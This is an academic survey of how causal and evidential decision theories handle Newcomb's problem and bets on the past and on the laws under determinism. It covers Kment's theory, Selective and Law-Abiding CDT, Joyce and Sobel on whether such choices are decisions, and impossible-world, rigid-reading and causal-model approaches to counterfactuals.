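The sum covers only the background states that are compatible with A, because an option has no real value to estimate unless it is "open", meaning compatible with the background state. The theory doesn't assume that you are free to do only what is open in this technical sense.

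### Newcomb's problem with and without determination

Suppose you are certain that the unaffected facts settle whether you take option A. Then A is open if and only if you take it, so assuming that A is open is the same as assuming that you take it. EDT uses your credences given that assumption, so the two theories agree.

Now suppose you are certain that the unaffected facts don't settle your choice. Every option is then certain to be open, the assumption changes nothing, and the theory agrees with CDT. If you aren't sure which situation you are in, you take a weighted average:

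U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A if your choice is settled) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A if it isn't)

The weight w is your credence that your choice is settled, given that A is open.

Suppose the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb problem is 99% accurate and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. If you are certain that your choice is settled, you use EDT's values, which are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so you should take one box. If you are certain that it isn't settled, your credence that the million is there is 0.5 whichever option you take. One box is then worth 500,000 and both are worth 501,000, so you should take both.

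For an intermediate case, suppose your credence that your choice is settled is 0.5, divided evenly between the two choices. Assuming that one-boxing is open removes the 0.25 of your credence on which the facts settle that you take both boxes. Another 0.25 is left for a settled choice and 0.5 for an unsettled one, so w is 1/3. By the same reasoning, w is also 1/3 for two-boxing:

- One box: 1/3 × 990,000 + 2/3 × 500,000 = 663,333
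- Both boxes: 1/3 × 11,000 + 2/3 × 501,000 = 337,667

The same calculation with other credences shows how quickly the advice changes.

| Credence that your choice is settled | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.01 | 502,462 | 498,538 |
| 0.5 | 663,333 | 337,667 |
| 1 | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Kment says only that the right choice in intermediate cases depends on the details of your credences. With the usual prizes, the break-even point is a credence of about 0.002 that the past fixes your choice, so almost any doubt about indeterminism is enough for one-boxing. Many people who take both boxes have never thought that they needed to be about 99.8% sure that the past leaves their choice open.

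Dorr's theory, like Kment's, tells you to take one box because of a small doubt, but in Dorr's theory the doubt is about whether the laws allow the predictor to make a mistake, and in Kment's it is about whether the past and the laws settle your choice. If they do settle it, Kment's theory tells you to take one box even though the predictor is sometimes wrong. If the past instead gives you a 99.99% chance of taking one box without settling your choice, Kment's theory tells you to take both.

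### A narrower dominance principle

A theory that recommends one-boxing to determinists is incompatible with the dominance argument as it stands. Kment takes the argument to rest on a principle that applies when the possibilities are divided into states in which each option has a definite outcome, and you are certain that which state obtains doesn't depend counterfactually on what you do. Under this principle, you should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state that you think might obtain.

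"Betting on the past" gives an independent reason to doubt this principle. Together with Lewis's view of counterfactuals, the principle implies that you should raise your hand, which guarantees that you lose a dollar.

Kment keeps the principle but adds a condition. Your credence in each state must be the same whether you assume that one option is open, assume that the other is open, or make neither assumption. The resulting principle is called Restricted Dominance.

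If you are certain that your choice in Newcomb's problem isn't settled, your credence that the million is there is 0.5 under all three assumptions, so Restricted Dominance applies and you should take both boxes. If you are certain that your choice is settled, your credence that the million is there is 0.99 on the assumption that one-boxing is open and 0.01 on the assumption that two-boxing is open, so the principle doesn't apply. If your credence that your choice is settled is 0.5, the figures are about 0.66 and 0.34, and the principle still doesn't apply.

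A committed two-boxer will object that the added condition relies on the evidential reasoning she rejects. Nothing she does can put a million in the box, so she sees no reason to care how likely the million is on the assumption that an option is open. Kment answers that an option has no real value unless it is open, so she has nothing to compare until she makes that assumption. The disagreement is then about whether she can sensibly evaluate an option by imagining that some fact she can't affect is different. Two-boxers who believe in determinism have to say that she can.

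### Betting on the laws

Kment's theory usually gives the expected answer when you are asked whether D is true. In the earlier example, your credence in D is 0.9, you are equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down, and H is a coin flip if D is false. Suppose both options are open if D is false. When you suppose that raising your hand is open, you rule out the case where D is true and you keep your hand down, which had a credence of 0.45. That leaves 0.45 for D out of a total of 0.55, so endorsing D is worth 0.82. Denying it is worth 0.1 out of 0.55, or 0.18.

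In "Newcomb on the past", with the same credences, raising your hand is worth 909,091 and keeping it down is worth 91,909. So here the theory, like EDT, agrees with Bet and disagrees with Two-box.

It doesn't always agree with Bet, however. In a case Kment calls "Law-Bet3", you can assert or deny a deterministic theory L, and you care only about being right. You are in a room with three blackboards, and you know that a random device decided which one would carry a true message:

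- The first says that L is true and that L and yesterday's state of the universe entail that you deny L. It had a 60% chance of being the true one.
- The second says that L is true and that L and yesterday's state entail that you assert L. It had a 10% chance.
- The third says that L is false, that the laws involve chance, and that you have a 1/7 chance of asserting L. It had a 30% chance.

Your credence in L is therefore 0.7. Your choice is also no evidence about L, since the probability that you assert it is 1/7 whether or not it is true. Yet you can assert L only if the second or third message is true, and of those two, only the second makes L true, so asserting L is worth 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. You can deny L only if the first or third message is true, and of those two, only the third makes L false, so denying L is worth 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. According to the theory, you should therefore deny L.

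Kment finds this plausible on reflection. If you suppose that you assert L, the first message must be false. The third was three times as likely to be the true one as the second, and only someone who treats her choice as evidence has a reason to change that ratio. But people who assert L in this situation are right 70% of the time, compared with 30% for people who deny it. Since Bet covers every case of this kind, the theory has to reject Bet as well as Two-box. You can get the same result without blackboards. In the earlier example, the advice switches to denying D if you are more than about 98.75% sure that you will deny it if it is true.

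Ahmed supports the usual verdict with the principle that if two bets have the same payoffs and you can't affect what they are about, you should bet on the proposition you are more confident is true. Kment answers with a case in which raising your hand is a bet on P and keeping it down is an equal bet against P. By Ahmed's principle, you should raise your hand if you are more confident that P is true. But you are certain to lose whether you raise it or keep it down, so neither option is better. This refutes the principle as stated, though it gives little support to denying L in the blackboard case, where each option has some chance of being right.

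Selective CDT has a different difficulty with "Betting on the laws". You aren't certain of D, so you don't know that denying D and being right would break a law. D may be false, in which case you could deny it lawfully. So you cross out no outcomes, and Selective CDT gives the same advice as ordinary CDT. If it uses Lewis's counterfactuals, that advice is to deny D. Elga notes that the theory was never meant to handle such cases on its own.

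*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* therefore adds to it either a different account of counterfactuals or a reading of the bet as about the laws of the actual world. With either addition, D stays fixed when you consider acting differently, so endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1.

These additions don't make Selective CDT redundant. Suppose a physicist convinces you that if D is true, the past and the laws entail that you won't endorse it. Endorsing D is then certain to be a mistake, since you can do it only if D is false. Under a version of CDT that merely holds D fixed, endorsing it is still worth 0.9. Selective CDT leaves out the outcome in which you endorse D and D is true, so endorsing D is worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.1.

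*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* gives a simpler example called "Betting on Betting". Someone offers you a bet that you won't actually take this very bet. Accepting wins you $100 if you don't actually take it and loses you $10 if you do. If "actually" refers to the actual world, CDT recommends accepting whenever you think you probably won't. With a credence of 0.95 that you will refuse, accepting is worth $94.50. Selective CDT leaves out the $100 outcome, which cannot happen if you accept, so accepting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0.

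### Where the two theories disagree

Kment objects that this package uses one repair for bets on the past and another for bets on the laws, and that it still fails when a bet also depends on chance. In his example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that was 60% likely to land tails. Raising your hand is a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. You get $1 if you win the bet and nothing if you lose. You are certain that determinism is true, and your choice is no evidence about how the coin landed.

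If you raise your hand, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, P is true, so you win if the coin landed tails. Kment's theory gives raising your hand a value of 0.4 and keeping it down a value of 0.6, so you should keep it down.

But each option could win or lose without breaking a law. On Kment's reading of Selective CDT, you therefore cross out nothing:

- Raise your hand: Cr(P) + 0.4 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 0.6 × Cr(P) + 0.4
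- Keep it down: 0.6 × Cr(P)

Raising your hand looks better by 0.4, although people who raise their hands win less often. Sandgren and Williamson's own formula excludes combinations of an option and a dependency hypothesis that cannot happen. This changes the numbers, but raising your hand still looks better. With a credence of 0.5 in P, raising your hand is worth 0.57 and keeping it down is worth 0.43.

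They could reach 0.4 and 0.6 by dividing the hypotheses more finely, so that each specified both how the coin landed and whether P was true. You would then cross out every case in which you raise your hand while P is true. But they define a dependency hypothesis as containing only what is needed to fix the outcome of each option, and when the coin lands heads, the outcomes are the same whether or not P is true. So they would have to change that definition and explain how finely to divide the hypotheses in other cases.

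Finer hypotheses would also threaten Sandgren and Williamson's treatment of Newcomb's problem, which recommends taking both boxes. Suppose a determinist divides her hypotheses by whether the past settles that she takes one box or both, as well as by what is in the opaque box. When she evaluates taking one box, she rules out every hypothesis on which the past settles that she takes both. When she evaluates taking both, she rules out every hypothesis on which the past settles that she takes one. On the remaining hypotheses, the probability of the million is 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both, so she should take one box, as Kment recommends. To keep recommending both boxes, Sandgren and Williamson need a reason to use the finer hypotheses for the coin and the coarser ones for the predictor.

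## Denying that a predetermined choice is a decision

Selective CDT and Kment's theory both change causal decision theory so that it gives sensible advice about bets on the past. A causal decision theorist could instead leave CDT as it is and deny that it applies to such bets. Decision theory ranks the options of someone who has a decision to make. If people in "Newcomb on the past" have no decision to make, it isn't true that they should keep their hands down, so Two-box is false. By the same reasoning, Bet is false if "Betting on the laws" isn't a decision. According to Sandgren and Williamson, most causal decision theorists who have discussed deterministic cases have responded this way.

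### Are both options open?

Jordan Howard Sobel argued for this view in *Infallible predictors* (1988), which is about Newcomb problems where the predictor can't make a mistake. An agent who treats herself as free to take one box or both has to regard a false prediction as possible, since she could always do the thing the predictor didn't predict. But she also believes that a false prediction is impossible. In a passage that Sandgren and Williamson quote, Sobel concludes that such an agent "cannot consistently so much as even think that both actions are open". She can only think that one of them is, and she won't know which until she knows what she is going to do.

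Few people expect to meet an infallible predictor, but Sandgren and Williamson point out that determinism has the same effect, because the past and the laws already entail what you will do. Someone convinced of determinism never thinks that the past and the laws leave her more than one option. If that stops a choice from being a decision, she never makes decisions, even about what to have for lunch. CDT would then escape Ahmed's bets only because it would not apply to any of her choices.

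Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, comes close to denying that a predetermined choice is a decision. Like Kment, Pruss assumes that you are trying to estimate how good each option would look to someone who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism is true, that person knows what you will do, so one of the two options has no defined value. Pruss concludes that an agent who is sure of determinism "cannot consistently deliberate", and that even an agent who merely takes it seriously has a problem. Kment avoids this conclusion by estimating the missing value on the assumption that it exists.

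Compatibilists, who think people can act freely in a deterministic world, will reject Sobel's premise. They think that, in a real sense, you can do any of several things even though the past has settled which one you will do. A French speaker can still speak French even if the past has determined that she will keep quiet all through dinner. If an option is open whenever you can take it in this sense, both options in "Betting on the past" are open too. A causal decision theorist could side with Sobel against the compatibilists, but then she has to win an argument about free will before she can defend two-boxing.

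According to *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel thinks the classic version of Newcomb's problem has a rational solution, even though the agent is sure, or nearly sure, that someone has already predicted what he will do.

### Joyce on how you frame a decision

On Joyce's version of the view, choosing lunch still counts as a decision. His version depends on how the decision is framed, meaning which states are listed along the top of the decision table. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, which Sandgren and Williamson quote, he argues that someone who frames a decision so that each state entails a single act "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one", because she is predicting what she will do instead of choosing it.

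If you are wondering whether to take an umbrella and your states are "rain" and "no rain", you can compare taking it with leaving it in each state, so you have a genuine decision. If one of your states is "rain, and the laws determine that you take an umbrella", you can't compare the acts in that state, because only one of them is possible. You can normally avoid such states because you only care about getting wet, but you can't avoid them in "Betting on the past". Your winnings there depend on P, and in a deterministic world both P and its negation entail what you do with your hand.

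This lets Joyce still count the ordinary Newcomb problem as a decision. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, quotes the first of Joyce's five conditions for a Newcomb problem, that each act has a matching brain state and that you are certain you will perform the act if and only if you were in that state earlier. So you can be certain that a past state of your brain matches your choice and still have a choice to make. You care about what is in the box, and a fallible predictor could have filled it or left it empty whichever state you were in.

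Richard Jeffrey came to think that people in Newcomb problems aren't making decisions at all, because they can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007) disagrees in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* He argues that an agent's beliefs about an act she is about to perform are closely tied to the act's immediate causes, so in making up her mind she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. That answer doesn't carry over to "Betting on the past", because the link between your hand and P there is an entailment, which nothing you learn about your own intentions can outweigh.

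It is less clear how far Joyce wants to take this. Elga reads him as denying only that such cases are genuine Newcomb problems, which is still enough to reject Two-box. Schwarz reports that in Ahmed's case about the laws, Joyce defends the advice to deny the theory you believe.

### Why should it matter what you want?

Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about a deterministic hypothesis H should affect whether you face a decision. Suppose you and a friend both believe in determinism, and each of you can raise a hand or keep it down. Your friend cares only about resting her arm, but you also care whether H is true. By Joyce's test she has a decision to make and you don't, though you both have the same two options and the same control over your arms. Elga's two cases also have the same options and credences, so anyone who calls only one of them a decision must say that the difference lies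 in what you want.

Compatibilists don't usually excuse people on the grounds that their choices were predetermined. If you leave your umbrella at home and get soaked, nobody will accept the excuse that the universe made the choice and you only found out about it. Sandgren and Williamson see no reason to accept that excuse in the problem "Betting on the past" either. You know that the past has settled which bet you take, but you don't know which, so you can treat both as open and think about which to take.

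Not knowing what you will do isn't enough to make it a decision, since you also don't know whether you will sneeze in the next minute, and sneezing isn't a decision. Unlike a sneeze, the position of your hand results partly from your deliberation.

### Barbara and Ian

Joyce argues that an agent in a deterministic case could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. He calls the question of what she should do "a wash". Sandgren and Williamson test this with "Betting on the past 2", the case in which Barbara and Ian disagree about a gamble. Each of the three possible states determines which bet the agent takes.

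| | P: you take the second bet | Q: you take the first bet | R: you take the first bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| Second bet | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q and Ian is practically certain of R, so it seems she should take the second bet and he the first. If we told both of them to do as they liked because decision theory offered no further guidance, they could fairly complain that we had ignored their disagreement about the world.

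The complaint is stronger than it looks, because CDT needs no rescuing here. Say that Barbara and Ian each have a credence of 0.98 in their favoured state and 0.01 in each of the others:

| | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara, CDT | −96 | 1 |
| Barbara, EDT or Selective CDT | −97 | 100 |
| Ian, CDT | 195 | 1 |
| Ian, EDT or Selective CDT | 197 | 100 |

According to all three theories, Barbara should take the second bet and Ian should take the first. A causal decision theorist who denies that these choices are decisions gives up a good answer she already had.

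The advice to Barbara is admittedly a little odd. She is 99% sure that the past has settled that she takes the first bet, so she is 99% sure that she won't follow it. Joyce could reply that we are only telling her which news she would prefer to hear. But a smoker who is almost sure to have a cigarette after lunch can still get good advice about whether to have one, and Barbara's position doesn't seem so different.

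"Partial determination", where the past rules out just one of three options, is even harder for this view to handle. By Sobel's and Joyce's standards, you still have a choice between the two remaining options, but you can't tell which two they are.

### States that don't depend on what you do

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* contains a more formal test for whether something is a decision. Williamson and Sandgren call it Act-State Independence:

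*A dependency hypothesis is true if and only if it would be true whichever option you took.*

Their slogan is that you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference. Whether a tablet would cure your headache depends on the tablet and on your head, and taking it doesn't change the fact that it would work. Almost every ordinary decision passes the test without anyone having to check. "Betting on the laws" fails it if Lewis is right about miracles:

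1. Suppose that D is true and you endorse it, so you are right.
2. If you had denied D, a miracle would have made it false, so you would have been right then too. The true dependency hypothesis is "right if you endorse D, right if you deny it".
3. Now take the closest world where you deny D. D is false there, so it may well be true in that world that you would have been wrong to endorse it.
4. If so, the true dependency hypothesis in that world is "wrong if you endorse D, right if you deny it". Which hypothesis is true therefore depends on what you do.

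On this proposal CDT makes no recommendation about the case, so it no longer recommends denying D, but it also doesn't recommend endorsing D, as nearly everyone thinks you should. Williamson and Sandgren try to explain this intuition away. They suggest that when we imagine the case, we think of a bet on whether D holds in the actual world. That bet passes the test, and CDT recommends endorsing D. A bet on D without the word "actual" is more like a bet on whether D would hold in whatever world you would be in if you acted differently. They have no strong intuition that rational agents should be able to make bets like that. Scientists can still endorse deterministic laws, because they are talking about the actual laws.

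Ahmed could get around the test by putting "actually" into the dependency hypotheses, so that each describes what your options would lead to in the actual world. Williamson and Sandgren admit that these hypotheses would pass the test, and that CDT would then give the wrong answer again. They reply that the move is unnatural, and that "dependency hypothesis" is a technical term that causal decision theorists may define as they like. Even so, a definition chosen to exclude the awkward cases is weak evidence that people in those cases have nothing to decide.

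The test is also difficult to use on both of Ahmed's cases. Even if "Betting on the past" fails it, a similar case passes. If scientists can bet on the actual laws, Ahmed's bettor can bet on the actual past and the actual laws together. CDT then recommends raising your hand and losing a dollar. Williamson and Sandgren therefore use Selective CDT for "Betting on the past" rather than claim that it isn't a decision.

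Elga points out that these arguments rule out only some ways of dividing up the states. Joyce considers just the four combinations of H and D, while Williamson and Sandgren assume Lewis's miracles and leave out cases where an option could have several outcomes in the same state. Elga's second proof covers the rest by showing that no set of dependency hypotheses can keep both H and D independent of your choice when your credence in D is above 1/2. You could equally well conclude that the cases aren't decisions or that they are decisions no suppositional theory can handle.

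### No fact about what to do

Schwarz is tempted by a different explanation. Joyce, like Williamson and Sandgren, treats an option as something that produces an outcome in each state, and then locates the problem in the states. Schwarz prefers to evaluate an option by supposing that you take it. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he suggests that this kind of supposition may be undefined for the propositions in Ahmed's cases, as division by zero is undefined. There would then be "no fact of the matter" about what you should do in either case.

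His earlier post *Decision-making under determinism* shows how supposition could fail, since nobody can vary your choice while holding both the past and the laws fixed. Brian Skyrms's chance-based version of CDT already gives no verdict about betting on the laws, as Ahmed noticed.

This explanation accounts for choices like what to order for lunch more easily than Sobel's does. When you suppose that you order the soup, your meal is the same whether the past or the laws would have had to be different, so you can leave that question open. It matters only when you care about the past or the laws themselves.

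Schwarz has to give up the intuition behind Bet, even though he shares it. If there is no fact of the matter, a scientist who is 90% sure of D but denies it when a colleague asks hasn't made a mistake.

### Choices made before the prediction

Some philosophers accept that there is a decision in Newcomb's problem but think you made it before the predictor filled the boxes. Neal attributes this view to Spohn, who applies it even to someone who hasn't thought about the question until the boxes are in front of her. On his account, however long she then thinks, she will only uncover a view already latent in her. Viger and colleagues similarly argue that the final choice comes from a process that began before the prediction. If they are right, your decision could have influenced the prediction, and a causal decision theorist would have a reason to take one box.

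Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, discusses a Being who has correctly predicted every player so far. According to Neal, Mackie thinks that if your earlier character determines your choice, it is "idle" to ask what you should do, but he is less dismissive of the question if your character doesn't rigidly determine the choice.

Neal answers Spohn and Viger with the common-sense observation that people can reconsider a view they used to hold and reach quite a different conclusion. Even if the past determined this change of mind, it counts against the idea that thinking only uncovers a decision you have already made. Similarly, the answer to a long division problem is fixed before you start, but you haven't worked it out yet.

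Moving the decision to an earlier time doesn't help with Elga's cases. It might put your choice before yesterday's prediction, but H is about the state of the world in 1900, before anyone now facing the choice was born.

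## Revising counterfactuals to keep both verdicts

If a causal decision theorist accepts that Elga's two cases are real decisions but still wants to endorse D in one and keep her hand down in the other, she has to reject Suppositional. Elga's proof assumes that propositions are sets of possible worlds, that impossible combinations get a credence of 0 on any supposition, that credences on a supposition obey the laws of probability, and that the same rule of supposition works for every decision. Four proposals each drop one of these assumptions by changing what counterfactuals mean or which ones count.

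### Impossible worlds

Suppose the past and the laws entail that you don't drop a cup. It sounds odd to say that Newton's laws would have been false if you had dropped it, or that the Big Bang would have gone differently. Nolan, in *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, avoids both claims by using impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not be. In the relevant one, you drop the cup even though the past and the laws are the same as ours and entail that you don't.

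*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* applies this idea to bets. Williamson and Sandgren evaluate counterfactuals at the nearest worlds, as Lewis does, but they give the most weight to matching our past and our laws, even if only an impossible world can match both. So they have to reject the natural thought that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one.

After that, a world is nearer the fewer impossible things happen in it. This condition is called Localised Impossibility. A world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much nearer than one where every proposition is true. Without the condition, every counterfactual would be true, because you could take any world where the consequent is false and add that it is also true, without moving the world further away. The condition also excludes worlds where you both raise your hand and keep it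 down. If you in fact endorse D, a world where you both endorse and deny it matches ours better than one where you only deny it, and you would still win there.

The theory then gives the expected advice about "Betting on the laws":

1. If D is true, the nearest worlds where you endorse D have our laws, so D is true there and you win.
2. If D is false, the nearest worlds where you endorse D also have our laws, so D is false there and you lose.
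3. So "I would win by endorsing D" is true exactly when D is true. By the same reasoning, "I would win by denying D" is true exactly when D is false.
4. Endorsing D is therefore worth Cr(D) and denying it is worth 1 − Cr(D), so you should endorse D if your credence in it is above 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to the past. If you are nearly certain that the universe was once in some particular state, you should endorse that claim, even if you are also certain of determinism. On Dorr's theory you may deny it, and Williamson and Sandgren count this difference as an advantage of their own theory.

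The proposal drops Elga's assumption that impossible combinations get a credence of 0. In the earlier example, where your credence in D is 0.9, holding both the past and the laws fixed gives you the same credences whichever option you suppose:

| Credence on the supposition of | H and D | H, not D | Neither | D, not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (hand up) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A2 (hand down) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

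Endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1. In "Newcomb on the past", with the usual prizes, raising your hand is worth 500,000 and keeping it down is worth 501,000. Both verdicts are right, but only because each row includes a credence of 0.45 in something that cannot happen.

One drawback is that counterfactual reasoning no longer always preserves entailment. If you had blinked once more, the past and the laws would have been the same. Together they entail that you didn't blink once more, but you can't conclude that if you had blinked once more, you wouldn't have. Dorr allowed such exceptions only for impossible suppositions, but on this theory they arise for almost anything you might have done differently in a deterministic world. Localised Impossibility limits the problem, since everything after the impossible moment is as normal as it can be. But Williamson and Sandgren don't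 defend an exact ranking, so it is unclear which inferences are safe.

Calculating expected utilities also requires a way to assign utilities to impossible worlds. Schwarz suggested a similar theory in *Decision-making under determinism*, but he worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren answer that an impossible world gets its utility from the outcomes that hold in it. If you keep your hand down in an impossible world where H is true, you get M + T, whatever contradictions that world contains. This works for Elga's cases, where it is clear which outcomes hold.

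The more serious difficulty is that they don't want the second verdict. They add Selective CDT because holding both the past and the laws fixed leaves you with the certain loss of a dollar in "Betting on the past". But Selective CDT also excludes the impossible outcomes that the new worlds introduced, so if you are certain of D, the finished theory tells you to raise your hand in "Newcomb on the past". Someone who wants both of Elga's verdicts has to use the impossible worlds without Selective CDT and accept the loss of the dollar.

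### Bets about the actual world

A rigid description picks out the same thing in every possible world. In the sentence "If France had won the 2022 World Cup final, the actual winners would have been disappointed", the phrase "the actual winners" still means Argentina, even though Argentina lost in the imagined world.

The second proposal in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* is to treat "Betting on the laws" as a bet on D@, the proposition that D is true of the actual world. Suppose D is true and you endorse D@. If you had denied D@, a miracle would have made D false. But D@ would still have been true, because it is about the actual world, so you would have lost. You would therefore win by endorsing D@ exactly when it is true, and the proposal doesn't need impossible worlds.

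The reading makes no difference for ordinary bets. Whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on how you bet, so a bet on rain and a bet on rain in the actual world pay out in the same circumstances.

This proposal gives up the assumption that propositions are sets of possible worlds. D@ is true in every possible world if D is true of our world, and false in every possible world otherwise. Under that assumption, D@ could only have probability 1 or 0, so you couldn't have a credence of 0.9 in it. There are independent reasons to allow credences between 0 and 1 in propositions that are necessarily true or necessarily false. An ancient astronomer could reasonably be unsure whether the evening star was the morning star, although both are Venus and Venus couldn't have been anything else. Still, Elga considers the change fairly fundamental and thinks its appeal depends on whether someone can build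 an alternative framework to support it.

The proposal also has an odd consequence for people in other possible worlds. Suppose that in a nearby world where D is false, your counterpart denies D@, the proposition about our world. Your counterpart loses the bet, even though D is false there, and could fairly complain, "I said that the world is not actually [D], and it's not!" Williamson and Sandgren agree that this is strange, but attribute it to the strangeness of using "actual" from someone else's point of view.

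Three cases challenge this approach. The most direct is "Betting on Laws*", in which someone stipulates that the bet is about D, not D@. CDT with Lewis's miracles then again recommends denying D, unless you agree with Williamson and Sandgren that this bet isn't a genuine decision. But Elga's case is already a bet on D, a particular theory. A defender of the rigid reading has therefore changed what Bet is about without showing that it is true.

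The other two are "Betting on the past" and "Betting on Betting", which offers $100 if you don't actually take the bet. Both count as genuine decisions when the descriptions are rigid, and ordinary CDT can recommend a sure loss in each. The impossible-worlds theory avoids "Betting on Laws*" because it holds D itself fixed and doesn't need to distinguish D from D@.

### Gallow's causal models

Gallow tries to keep the laws and the past fixed without appealing to impossible worlds. Gallow starts from the idea that we evaluate some counterfactuals by holding fixed whatever the supposed event doesn't influence. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems you would have won if you had bet, because your decision made no difference to the coin.

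A causal model makes this precise. Let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, let C be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be your winnings in dollars. A structural equation states how W depends on the others:

W := B × C

In fact B is 0 and C is 1. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, you change B to 1, leave C at 1 and recalculate, which gives W = 1. The model has to be correct, and for a model with one equation Gallow sets three conditions:

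- The variables are distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible.
- The equation still holds in nearby worlds where B and C have other values.
- Neither B nor C influences the other.

Now suppose you are certain that determinism is true and that there are no miracles, and you choose between two bets:

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
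| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

With Lewis's counterfactuals, CDT recommends b. If you take a, you get $10, but you would have won $11 with b because a miracle would have occurred. If you take b, you get $1, but you would have got nothing with a. With Dorr's counterfactuals, CDT makes the same mistake in a parallel bet on the initial conditions of the universe.

On Gallow's theory you should take a in both cases, because your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions. He argues for this from the premise that one variable influences another only if its value settles the other's value throughout the nearby worlds. Suppose, with Lewis, that the nearby worlds where you choose differently all contain miracles. Our own world contains no miracle, but other nearby worlds where you make the same choice in a slightly different way do. So your choice doesn't settle whether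 there is a miracle. A similar argument covers the initial conditions if you follow Dorr.

The argument depends on counting other worlds as nearby even when the supposition is already true. Gallow has a separate reason for counting them. Slight differences in Jesus's childhood could have prevented the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, but if only the actual world counted, his birth would have been enough to settle that it would happen.

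Gallow can now say that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same. To avoid a contradiction he gives up a principle of inference, a more exact version of Dorr's third premise:

*If Q would have been true had P been true, and R would have been true had P been true, and Q and R together necessitate S, then S would have been true had P been true.*

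The principle fails because the theory requires the variables in a model to be distinct. One correct model contains your choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains your choice and the initial conditions. No correct model contains all three, because given the actual initial conditions and no miracle, only one choice is possible. So the theory gives no verdict on whether the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same.

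This is also how Gallow's proposal avoids Elga's proof. In the running example, holding both D and H fixed would require credences of 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H on the supposition that you raise your hand, which Elga's second result rules out. Gallow can get both verdicts by using 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other because he never has to combine them.

Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and the most damaging for a decision theory is about combining bets. Suppose you are confident that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions were c. You should accept a deal that pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs $1 if there is one, and also a deal that pays $1 if the initial conditions were c and costs $1 if they weren't. If the two are offered as a single deal, you gain $2 if both propositions are true, lose $2 if both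 are false and otherwise break even. (Schwarz's payoffs for the combined deal are slightly different, but the argument needs them to be the exact sum of the separate payoffs.) No correct model covers the combined deal, so Gallow can't say whether you should accept it.

Gallow had already discussed a similar bet on the conjunction of the two propositions and concluded that it isn't clear what you should do. You don't control the laws or the initial conditions, but you might still control whether both are as they are. In one uncontroversial example of this, you can't control whether a coin lands heads or whether it lands tails, but you can make sure it lands neither by not flipping it.

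In reply to Schwarz, he recasts the coin example as a set of bets. Suppose you take a bet by flipping the coin. It can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for $1 if the coin doesn't land heads, and reasonable to pay 50 cents for $1 if it doesn't land tails, but foolish to bet that it will land neither heads nor tails. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Schwarz's combined deal pays exactly what the separate deals would pay. The bet on neither is not the sum of the other two bets, which together cost $1 and always pay $1.

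Gallow hopes that someone will develop richer models in which variables can overlap. Schwarz doubts that this would help Gallow. In a model that included your choice, the laws and the initial conditions, changing your choice would have to change the laws, change the initial conditions or produce something impossible, and Gallow set out to avoid all three of these positions.

Another of Schwarz's objections forced a repair. Suppose the laws have a certain form with one adjustable number, which is in fact 1 but could have been 0. Given the actual initial conditions, if the number is 1, some event happens and you don't bet against it, and if the number is 0, the event never happens and you do bet against it. Now consider a model with a variable for whether the laws have that *form*. Every combination of values is possible, so the variables count as distinct. If the form of the laws and the initial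 conditions are held fixed, you bet against the event only if the number is 0, so the model implies that you would have won if you had bet.

Gallow conceded that he had oversimplified the theory, and he restored a condition from earlier work. Under this condition, a model has to meet the three requirements both in our world and in the worlds you reach by changing its variables. Schwarz finds this odd, because a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure from ours, and it is unclear why our models should have to fit it.

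### Letting the decision choose the reading

McNamara keeps possible worlds and the ordinary logic of counterfactuals, but lets the decision determine which counterfactuals count. Counterfactuals depend on context. If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons or catapults, depending on whether you are thinking about modern armies or Caesar's. In *Counterfactuals, Compatibilism, and Rational Choice*, Stalnaker (2021) also uses the puzzle about determinism to re-examine the role of counterfactuals in practical reasoning. McNamara describes a later manuscript by Stalnaker as a broadly similar response.

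The proposal drops Elga's assumption that one rule of supposition works for every decision. Elga suggested a simple version that holds the laws fixed in "Betting on the laws" and the past fixed in "Newcomb on the past". This version gives both verdicts but needs a general rule for deciding what to hold fixed.

McNamara's rule starts from a question that the decision raises, such as "How much money is in the opaque box?" The possible answers divide up the worlds you think might be actual, and they must meet three conditions:

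- Your choice has no causal influence on which answer is true.
- Each answer is compatible with each of your options.
- Each answer, together with an option, settles the outcome.

You then hold the true answer fixed when you suppose that you choose differently. The condition about causal influence rules out questions whose answers your choice might affect. If a man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, you should hold fixed whether he is a villain, but not whether someone smashes the windscreen, because paying him might prevent that.

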